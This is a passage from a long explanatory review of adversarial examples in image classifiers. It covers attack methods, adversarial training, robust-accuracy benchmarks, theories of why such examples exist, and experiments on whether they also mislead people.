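$L$ is the loss, $f$ here gives the network's full output, $\alpha$ is the size of one step, and "proj" trims any change beyond the limit back to it. With a limit of 8 and a step of 2, for instance, a pixel's total change might grow from 7 to 9 and then be trimmed to 8. Researchers call this projected gradient descent, or PGD, and usually start it from a small random perturbation. A targeted version lowers the loss for the attacker's chosen label instead of raising it for the correct one.

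### Attacking a network from outside

All these methods need the gradient, and calculating it requires the network's parameters. An attack that uses the parameters is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have them and has two main options. One is to submit many altered images, watch how the probabilities change, and keep the alterations that help. The other is to attack a different network and hope that the altered image also fools the target.

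Szegedy and colleagues were most surprised that perturbations made to fool one network could also fool another. Of the perturbations they made against a digit classifier with two layers of 200 units, 20.3% also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units. Of those made against the smaller network, 6.6% fooled the larger one. Random noise, though bigger than the perturbations, never fooled either network. Some perturbations also transferred between networks trained on separate sets of digit images. Adversarial examples therefore can't all be accidents of one network's training, though most of these didn't transfer.

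### Adversarial training

The main defence is to train on the attacks. Adversarial training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest error on the worst perturbation within the limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

The inner part is an attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on the examples it produces. Each update changes the network, so the attacks have to be regenerated every time.

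Szegedy and colleagues had tried a version of adversarial training, but their optimiser was too slow for extensive experiments. The gradient-sign method made such training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked digits equal weight in training, and the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

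In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues replaced the single step with repeated ones, and most later work does the same. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) that the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computing time.

### Estimating robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no perturbation within the limit makes the network misclassify them. Nobody can check every perturbation of a 150,528-number image, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. These attacks may miss perturbations that would cause an error, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one.

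The bound varies, and Reznik and colleagues set it at 4/255 when they tested Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million parameters that was adversarially trained on ImageNet. The model scored 63.9% against a 100-step PGD attack and 62.3% against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, including one that needs no gradients. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool for measuring robustness. *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, reports that when researchers used AutoAttack to retest published defences, almost all were less robust than the original papers had reported.

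A defence can also beat AutoAttack without being robust, for example by making the gradient useless to an attacker. RobustBench therefore accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against one defence, and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

### How robust networks are now

Ordinary training gives essentially no protection. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel pictures in ten categories. It scored 94.78% on unaltered pictures and 0% under attack with a limit of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under attack with adversarial training on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic.

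*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised that to 75.28% without further training. The method replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself, on the theory that small variations carry little information but that an attacker can exploit them. The gradient through such a value is zero, so part of the gain could come from obstructing the attack, although AutoAttack partly checks for this with its gradient-free component. The same method gave 62.12% on ImageNet. Both results were still RobustBench records when Bunzel reviewed the leaderboard in July 2026 for *VanillaBench* (2026), but the leaderboard's newest entry dated from 2024.

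Two papers report higher ImageNet figures than those on that list. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with a billion parameters on about a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they used shrunken images and two-step attacks for most of the training, then finished with full-sized images and three-step attacks. The model reached 71.0%. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% under AutoAttack.

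| Test and L∞ limit | Network | Unaltered images | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training (Salvatore and colleagues) | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same, with averaging (Amini and colleagues) | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (Reznik and colleagues) | 79.7% | 62.3% |
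| ImageNet, 4/255 | Billion-parameter transformer (Wang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The Swin-L figures come from a random sample of 1,000 photographs. On RobustBench's 5,000, they are slightly lower, at 78.9% without an attack and 59.6% with one. Robust accuracy also counts as errors the photographs that a network got wrong before the attack. Of the photographs that Swin-L recognised at first, the attack changed the answer on about 22%.

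Bunzel found that adversarially trained ImageNet models were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary pictures than normally trained models of the same design. Robustness also carries over unevenly to other kinds of change. The billion-parameter transformer, trained only against L∞ attacks, scored 70.4% under an L2 limit of 2 but 46.7% under a limit of 75 on the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the numbers.

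#### Is 100% possible?

More data and computing power alone probably won't make networks fully robust to adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 as it stands. Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and extrapolated the trend. They projected that accuracy on adversarial images would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. They estimated that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Both figures extrapolate very far from one family of networks. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off on ImageNet, though their networks were further from any ceiling.

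Three of the researchers then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had got wrong, and were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had labelled all the other pictures in the test correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. That assumption favours them, and three team members are a very small sample. Still, some of the pictures plainly no longer matched their labels. The team judged 727 to be invalid, and in 39% of those the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer.

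Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Those pictures explain why nobody could score 100%, but the gap is about 17 points with or without them, so they don't explain why the network does worse than people.

#### Models that handle both images and text

Training on huge collections of captioned pictures has not made models immune to adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP, a widely used model that learned to match pictures with captions, is vulnerable to them. So is Qwen3-VL, the model that described a dog as a tabby cat. Bartoldson and colleagues' attack targeted a different network, but GPT-4 still labelled only 44% of their 2,629 pictures correctly, compared with 64% for the people.

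*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested 36 vision models, some of them trained on captions, and found that they were vulnerable however they were trained, although more data and larger models helped. But the attacks included random perturbations, masks and changes of style, so despite the paper's title, the result mostly concerns degraded pictures rather than perturbations that an attacker has optimised against a network.

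Adversarial training could in principle protect these models too. Wang and colleagues' transformer learned from captions through CLIP's text encoder, which they left unchanged, so the transformer is in effect the image half of such a model. It still misclassifies 29% of ImageNet photographs under attack.

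## Why image classifiers have adversarial examples

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. The main explanations attribute them to the network's arithmetic, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, the photographs a network learns from, or the way the network stores what it has learned. If the cause is geometry, people should have adversarial examples too, but if it is what networks learn from photographs, networks and people may be relying on different evidence.

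### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that image classifiers have adversarial examples because networks respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. Thousands of tiny changes, each chosen to push a score in the same direction, can therefore add up to a large shift in that score.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, turned this idea into a prediction about distances. Suppose that someone makes many copies of an image, adding random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number, and that the classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the copies wrong. If the classifier is linear, the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

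$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $\mu$ of the area to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 implies an error at a distance of 0.23 from the original picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so a typical noisy copy is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$ from the original, more than 20 times as far. A classifier can therefore get 99% of noisy copies right and still have an adversarial example much closer to the original than those copies typically are.

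Ford and colleagues then attacked several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the nearest error they could find was at roughly the distance the formula predicts. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image "miniature poodle". The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. The fit is only rough, though. A different attack on the same image produced the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024.

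Near-linearity can't be the whole explanation. Salvatore and colleagues point out that it doesn't easily account for the success of many-step attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD). If the network were linear near the image, one big step would work as well as many small ones.

On this account, networks and people could use the same patterns and differ only in how they add up the evidence. That leaves the question of why networks make more mistakes than people on noisy images, a finding Ford and colleagues cite as established.

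### Errors that geometry forces on any classifier

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used an artificial task instead of images. The network had to classify points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, one network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then ran an attack that moved points only along their own sphere, so the correct answer never changed. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

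They proved that something like this has to happen. If a classifier is right on a share $p$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions. In 500 dimensions, an accuracy of 99% caps the distance at about 0.10, and even one error in ten million caps it at about 0.23. This is because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one draws the equator. The best way to keep errors away from most points is to gather them in a cap around one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the surface has to reach almost to the equator, and so comes close to nearly everything.

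The theorem doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it would hold for a person who sorted the points. Ford and colleagues applied a similar theorem to noisy pictures and showed that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. If a person looked at CIFAR-10 pictures with the same noise as before and made one mistake in a billion, at least half of the noisy pictures would be within 0.60 of a mistake. That is less than 3 steps out of 255 per number if the change is spread evenly. This doesn't prove that people have adversarial examples, because the theorem makes the strong assumption that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, and people also make mistakes when their attention wanders. A person whose mistakes came only from the picture might have an error rate far lower than one in a billion, which would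 make the distance larger. The theorem also applies only to pictures that are already noisy, not to clean ones.

The bound doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simpler network, with units that square their inputs, learned to separate the two spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. When they trained it on only a million points, it still made no errors in 20 million random tests, but the attack again found adversarial examples.

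With real images, a classifier's error rate seems to limit the distance to its nearest errors much less tightly than it does with spheres. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and was on average 6.59 away from them. An ordinary convolutional network had a slightly lower error rate, 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average, about five times closer than its error rate required. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

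### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks respond to adversarial perturbations because the perturbations contain real evidence. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two labels, written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it goes with the right label on average:

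$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker has made the most damaging small change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A cat's ears are presumably a useful and robust feature for recognizing cats. A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats could be useful too, but an attacker can reverse it with changes nobody would notice. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns to use both kinds of feature.

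To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks completely mislabelled to a person, with cats labelled "deer", ships labelled "truck" and so on. They took each photograph from an ordinary training set, picked a wrong label, and perturbed the photograph until an ordinary network gave it that label. They then put the perturbed photograph in the new set with the wrong label. They trained another network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

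In one version, the researchers chose the wrong labels at random. In the other, they moved every class to the next label on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". A network that learned the visible shapes from the second version would label ordinary cats "deer" and get almost every image wrong.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
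| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, every class moved to the next label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's labels into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so guessing would score 10%. The network recognised many cats although it had never seen one labelled correctly, so the perturbations must have carried information about what real cats look like in photographs. The version that moves every class to the next label is more convincing than the one with random labels, because its visible patterns would lead the network to the wrong answer. With random labels, a perturbation might slightly strengthen a visible pattern that belongs to the new label, and a published response to the paper found that this could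 account for a small part of the accuracy.

They also ran the reverse experiment, removing the fragile patterns. For each training photograph, they altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network represented the two in almost the same way. The altered pictures contain mostly the patterns that network uses. After ordinary training on these pictures, a new network correctly classified 48.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack with an L2 limit of 0.25, compared with 4.5% after ordinary training on the original photographs. At a limit of 0.5, the figures were 21.9% and 0%.

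This explanation most strongly supports the idea that networks and people process images differently. A network that calls a perturbed image of a dog a cat is responding to features that distinguish cats from dogs in its training data. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon" because the network's answer looks absurd only by human ideas of which images are similar. But they assumed, without testing human subjects, that people don't use these features because the changes are too small to see.

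*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features are small pieces of patterns people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. If so, the network is responding too strongly to a small part of something people would recognize.

Some adversarial examples don't work this way. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing about ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one network's weights.

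### Features that share the same units

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern of activity across many units. Two features can then overlap, so activating one slightly activates the other. Write $a_i$ for how active feature $i$ is and $v_i$ for its pattern, scaled to length one. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

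$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

When features overlap, each active feature adds a little to the readings of the others, and the sum of these additions is called interference. It usually stays small because an ordinary photograph activates only a few features at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 1,000 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising every one of them by 0.02 adds $1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.02 = 1$ to the cat reading, as much as a real cat might.

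Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature was active less often, the networks represented more features and became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Adversarial training reduced the number of features represented and halved the average interference between them.

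*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter test. Small networks had to pass the evidence for each class through a narrow middle layer, then name the class with the most evidence. The researchers could calculate the best attack exactly from the overlaps between features, and the perturbations they found by projected gradient descent (PGD) pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the middle layer had as many units as there were classes, the features no longer overlapped, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

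Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer from one network to another. Networks tend to arrange features that often occur together in the data so that they interfere less with each other. If the data determine the arrangement, separately trained networks have the same overlaps and therefore the same weaknesses. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% when features occurred independently of one another to 98% when the data determined the whole arrangement.

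The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. With 2 units in that layer, the overlaps between classes predicted the side effects of an attack well (a correlation of 0.89). For instance, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With 10 units, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. So overlap between classes in that layer isn't the only weakness, and Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet18, a standard image classifier, so they could only show that adversarially trained versions had internal activity that was easier to break down into separate features, and that in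 the network's last stage PGD attacks activated about 2.8 times as many features as clean images did.

Neither study deals with people. The brain also has to represent many things with a limited number of neurons. If it packs features together in a similar way, superposition gives no reason to expect people to be immune to adversarial examples. People might still be immune because their brains arrange features differently or because feedback suppresses the interference between features.

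### Labels that cover almost all of image space

Salvatore and colleagues, in 2026, looked at everything a network would call a cat, rather than at what happens near one photograph. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a label $c$ as the set of all images to which it gives that label with a probability above 90%:

$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\}$$

$D$ is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample from the set, they start with random static and change it step by step to raise the probability of "cat", stopping once that probability passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times and measure how many directions the samples vary in.

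Their main measure is the participation ratio. It uses the variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal axes, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that variation along one is uncorrelated with variation along the others:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $3^2/3 = 3$. If they vary ten times as much in one direction as in another, it is $11^2/101 \approx 1.2$, so directions with little variation add little to the ratio.

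The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and about 10 for the photographs in one class. A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. For ImageNet, the figures were over 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. Since volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that there are exponentially many images that a network confidently classifies as a cat but a person would not.

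#### From dimension to distance

The proposed link to adversarial examples is that a set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, including photographs of dogs. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for an idealised case in which the set is a filled ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance to it from a random image is

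$$\mathbb{E}\,[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big(0,\; \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R\Big)^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a squared amount of 1/6 on average, so each missing direction adds 1/6. The second term covers the directions in which it does extend. There, only the part of the gap that exceeds the ellipsoid's radius counts.

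With 10 dimensions out of 3,072, the first term is about 510, nearly as much as the squared distance between two random images. With 3,060 dimensions, it is 2. The researchers estimate that with both terms included, the squared distance falls from roughly 500 to 50. A standard attack on CIFAR-10, which can change each number by up to 8/255, covers a squared distance of at most 3. The ellipsoid therefore explains why higher-dimensional sets should be closer, but the distances it predicts are still much larger than those of adversarial examples.

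#### CLIP and 18 networks

CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions, gave similar results. The set for each caption contained every image that scored at least 0.6 as a match. That is twice the typical score of a real photograph with a simple caption, so typical photographs of bedrooms fall outside the set for "a photo of a bedroom". For captions such as this one, the participation ratio was above 135,000. The control caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave a statistically indistinguishable result, so the size of these sets evidently has little to do with what the caption means.

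They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robust accuracy. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the best. Random static also had to change more before those networks confidently gave it a label. Some of the samples from the most robust networks looked like the right animal. Horses, dogs and deer were recognisable in one network's lowest-dimensional sets, which had ratios of 80 to 140. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

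These results are correlations, since nobody tested whether lowering the dimension directly makes a network more robust. The finding about distance is also nearly true by definition, because a robust network is one whose output changes only when the image changes a lot. The correlation is also weak for networks of intermediate robustness. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples looked like static.

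#### Is the human figure comparable?

The claim about people rests on the figures of 10 to 20, which describe photographs. Nobody measured the set of images that people would confidently call a cat, and that set is clearly bigger. If you add invisible noise to any photograph of a cat, in any direction, a person still sees a cat. So strictly speaking, the human set extends in all 3,072 directions as well.

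Salvatore and colleagues don't discuss this objection, but their measure partly addresses it. Suppose the pixel values in cat photographs have a standard deviation of a quarter of the full range, and the photographs have a participation ratio of 10. Adding random noise of 2 steps out of 255 raises the ratio only to 10.02, because directions with so little variation barely affect it.

With visible noise, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 54 if each picture is an equal blend of a cat photograph and static, and about 1,100 if it is one part photograph to three parts static. The true ratio for people therefore depends on how much static they can tolerate and still recognize the cat, which the study didn't test.

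The sampling method also raises the network's figure. Pure static has a participation ratio of 3,072. If an ordinary network needs only a tiny change to classify static as a cat, the samples are still almost pure static, so their ratio has to be close to 3,072. If the researchers had started from photographs of dogs and ships and changed them just enough to be classified as cats, the samples would have varied about as much as photographs do, and the ratio would have been low. They did measure distances from photographs, which were slightly shorter than the distances from static and closely related to them across networks, so the closeness is real for photographs too. But the contrast between 3,060 and 10 can't measure how far human and machine categories differ, because it compares static that a network classifies as a cat with photographs that people took.

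An ordinary network confidently classifies a barely altered patch of static as a cat, while a person sees only static. These samples are fooling images, which means that none of the network's ten labels is correct for them.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Stevinson and colleagues accept that near-linearity makes gradient attacks possible, and argue that the overlaps between features determine which directions of perturbation fool the network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations in the mislabelled-photograph experiment activate interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary photographs, so a new network can learn from them. Either fragile features or superposition could therefore explain the experiment's result.

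Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects robustness and superposition directly. A small network had to store 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. After adversarial training, it dropped exactly the 70 weak features, so it had fewer features to pack together. However, the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so it is not very surprising that the network dropped the weak ones.

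Researchers still disagree about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to how it appears in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. To settle this, researchers would need to change the overlaps in a realistic network while keeping its training data fixed. The narrow layers in the CIFAR-10 transformers do this only in part, because they affect only the last step.

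Some experiments do rule out single causes:

- **Unavoidable geometry** can't explain most of the vulnerability. Adversarial training raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to over 70% without changing the number of dimensions or the photographs in the test.
- **Near-linearity** alone gives no reason why a network trained on perturbed, mislabelled photographs should recognise ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues add that less linear classifiers are not more robust.
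- **Fragile features in the data** aren't necessary. The networks with random weights that Daniely and Mehalel studied have learned nothing from any data, yet they have adversarial examples too. Nakkiran's perturbations point the same way for trained networks.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that fragile features can't explain why the high-dimensional sets they describe are smaller overall in robust networks, which don't just ignore particular features. But a network that stopped responding to thousands of faint patterns would need larger and more visible changes before it classified static as a cat, and the resulting images would vary in fewer directions. The size of the set may therefore be another measure of vulnerability rather than a separate cause of it.

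Only the explanation based on fragile features implies that networks and people rely on different evidence. That implication assumes that people are insensitive to the patterns in adversarial perturbations, which researchers can test by showing people the perturbed images.

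## Whether adversarial images also mislead people

Nobody can calculate a gradient through a person to find out which pixels to change. Every attempt to mislead people with adversarial images has therefore used perturbations built against neural networks. Researchers show people the altered images and test whether the effect carries over.

It is also unclear what would count as misleading a person. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) makes the usual assumption that the original label stays correct after a small perturbation, so a person who gives the altered image a different label has made a mistake. If an adversarial example were instead defined as an image on which a network and a person disagree, no adversarial example could fool a person. The assumption that the label stays correct becomes less safe as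 perturbations get larger, and the largest effects on people have come from fairly large perturbations.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about a fifteenth of a second each, followed by a burst of high-contrast noise. With more time, people hardly ever confuse a cat with a dog, so a small effect would be hidden. A brief glimpse also gives the brain little time to use its feedback connections, so its processing should be more like a single pass through a network.

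To make the perturbations, the researchers attacked ten convolutional networks at once, because an attack that fools many networks is more likely to fool one it was not designed for. They also put a filter in front of each network to blur the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. The perturbations could change each pixel's value by at most 32 steps out of 255, which people could easily see on the screen.

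In each session, people chose between two labels (cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage). Some pictures had a perturbation towards the wrong label. Others had the same perturbation turned upside down, which kept its strength and texture but meant it no longer lined up with the picture. On two networks that the researchers had held back for testing, the upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5% of answers.

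| Choice | People tested | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

About two thirds of the people in each row did worse with the aligned perturbation than with the flipped version, whereas about half should have if alignment made no difference. Veerabadran and colleagues reported the same data again in 2023, giving an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the flipped version.

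More errors could just mean that the perturbation hid a useful feature, such as the shape of an ear. So the researchers also showed pictures for which both labels were wrong. For instance, they might perturb an aeroplane towards "dog" and make the person choose between "cat" and "dog". For all three pairs of labels, people chose the targeted label more than half the time. Hiding part of an aeroplane wouldn't make it look more like a dog than a cat, so this is better evidence than the error rates. The bias was clear in people's quicker answers but not statistically significant in the slowest third.

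People without a time limit were generally not fooled. Four of the six people who glimpsed one perturbed image of a spider called it a snake, but with more time it looks like a spider. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback in the brain might make people more robust once they have time to use it, or that people might be just as vulnerable to some other perturbation that an attack on one-pass networks can't produce.

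The error rates were also hard to interpret. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-or-dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with the aligned perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They inferred that perturbations of this size might be obscuring parts of the animal.

### Guessing the machine's label

People may see why an image fooled a machine even when it doesn't fool them. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people about a machine that names pictures but sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess its answer. They mainly used fooling images, which are patterns that contain no real object. For example, AlexNet had confidently labelled one round golden blob "bagel". In the first of eight experiments, people saw 48 such images, each with AlexNet's label and a label picked at random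 from those given to the other images. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In a harder version of the task, people saw all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them picked the machine's label more often than guessing would predict. When people were asked only "What is this?", 90% did. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people and networks must give weight to some of the same features.

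In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same answers and got a very different figure. When people had 48 labels to choose from, they agreed with the machine on 10.1% of the images, compared with the 2.1% expected from guessing.

Both figures are correct. The 88% is a share of people, and the 10.1% is a share of answers. Someone who guesses will match the machine on one image in 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone who matched it on two or more images as agreeing with it, along with half of those who matched it on exactly one. A person could disagree with the machine on 46 images out of 48 and still count. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how a group of blindfolded people would score under this rule:

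$$P(\text{2 or more matches}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{1 match}) \approx 0.264 + 0.186 = 0.45$$

So the rule would count 45% of people who couldn't see the pictures as agreeing with the machine. If everyone had a 10% chance of matching the machine on each image, the rule would count about 98% of them as agreeing. The rule is a reasonable test of whether people do better than guessing, but it doesn't measure how much they agree with the machine. None of the 335 people who chose from all 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images.

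Still, 10% agreement is nearly five times what guessing would give. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement varied widely between images. One image labelled "chainlink fence" does look like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, though, people agreed with the machine's label no more often than chance. The researchers suspected that on most of the others, people were using a colour or a curve to rule out labels that obviously didn't fit.

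To test this, Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the images, with four labels to choose from for each. One image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network called it a volcano. In one condition, the other labels for it were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all have a bright curve too. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time in this condition and 49.8% when the other three labels were random, compared with 25% for guessing. Some drop was to be expected, because the researchers picked the competing labels by eye to suit the image. The comparison with the network is more telling, because it was over 99% confident in "volcano" even though it had all of those labels and hundreds of others available.

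Dujmović and colleagues found no agreement between people and networks on other images. They made new patterns resembling television static, each of which AlexNet or another network confidently labelled as an object, and asked people which of three matched a given label. People did no better than chance, either overall or on any single image. Another test used images on which ten networks agreed. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time when the other available labels also suited the image. If the networks agreed because they detected something that people also look for, people should have agreed with them much more often.

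The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone doubted that their participants truly recognised most of the images. They distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier can't express this distinction, because it has to pick a label from its list. People can often see why a machine labelled an image "bagel", but this doesn't show that they take the image for a bagel.

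Fooling images also have no correct label, so this dispute could not settle whether a faint perturbation of an ordinary photograph affects people. Zhou and Firestone tested some perturbed pictures, but most of the changes were easy to see. They doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the famous panda image, and suggested that this might be due to the limits of the eye rather than how people recognise animals.

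### Two pictures side by side

Veerabadran and colleagues returned to perturbed photographs, with much smaller changes of 2 to 16 steps out of 255. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture, so the visible object couldn't bias them towards either one, and let them look for as long as they liked.

Each version of this task has a weakness, so the researchers ran three, with nearly 400 people in each. The table uses "cat" as the example target.

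| The two versions | Question | What the design rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat pushed towards "cat", and the same cat pushed away from it | Which is more cat-like? | Confusion over an odd question | One perturbation might simply sharpen the cat and the other blur it |
| An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation flipped left to right | Which is more cat-like? | Differences in the strength or texture of the noise | The unflipped version might look more distorted |
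| An omelette pushed towards "cat", and the same omelette pushed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks: which is more truck-like? | A general preference for the sharper or more distorted picture | People might interpret such a strange question in different ways |

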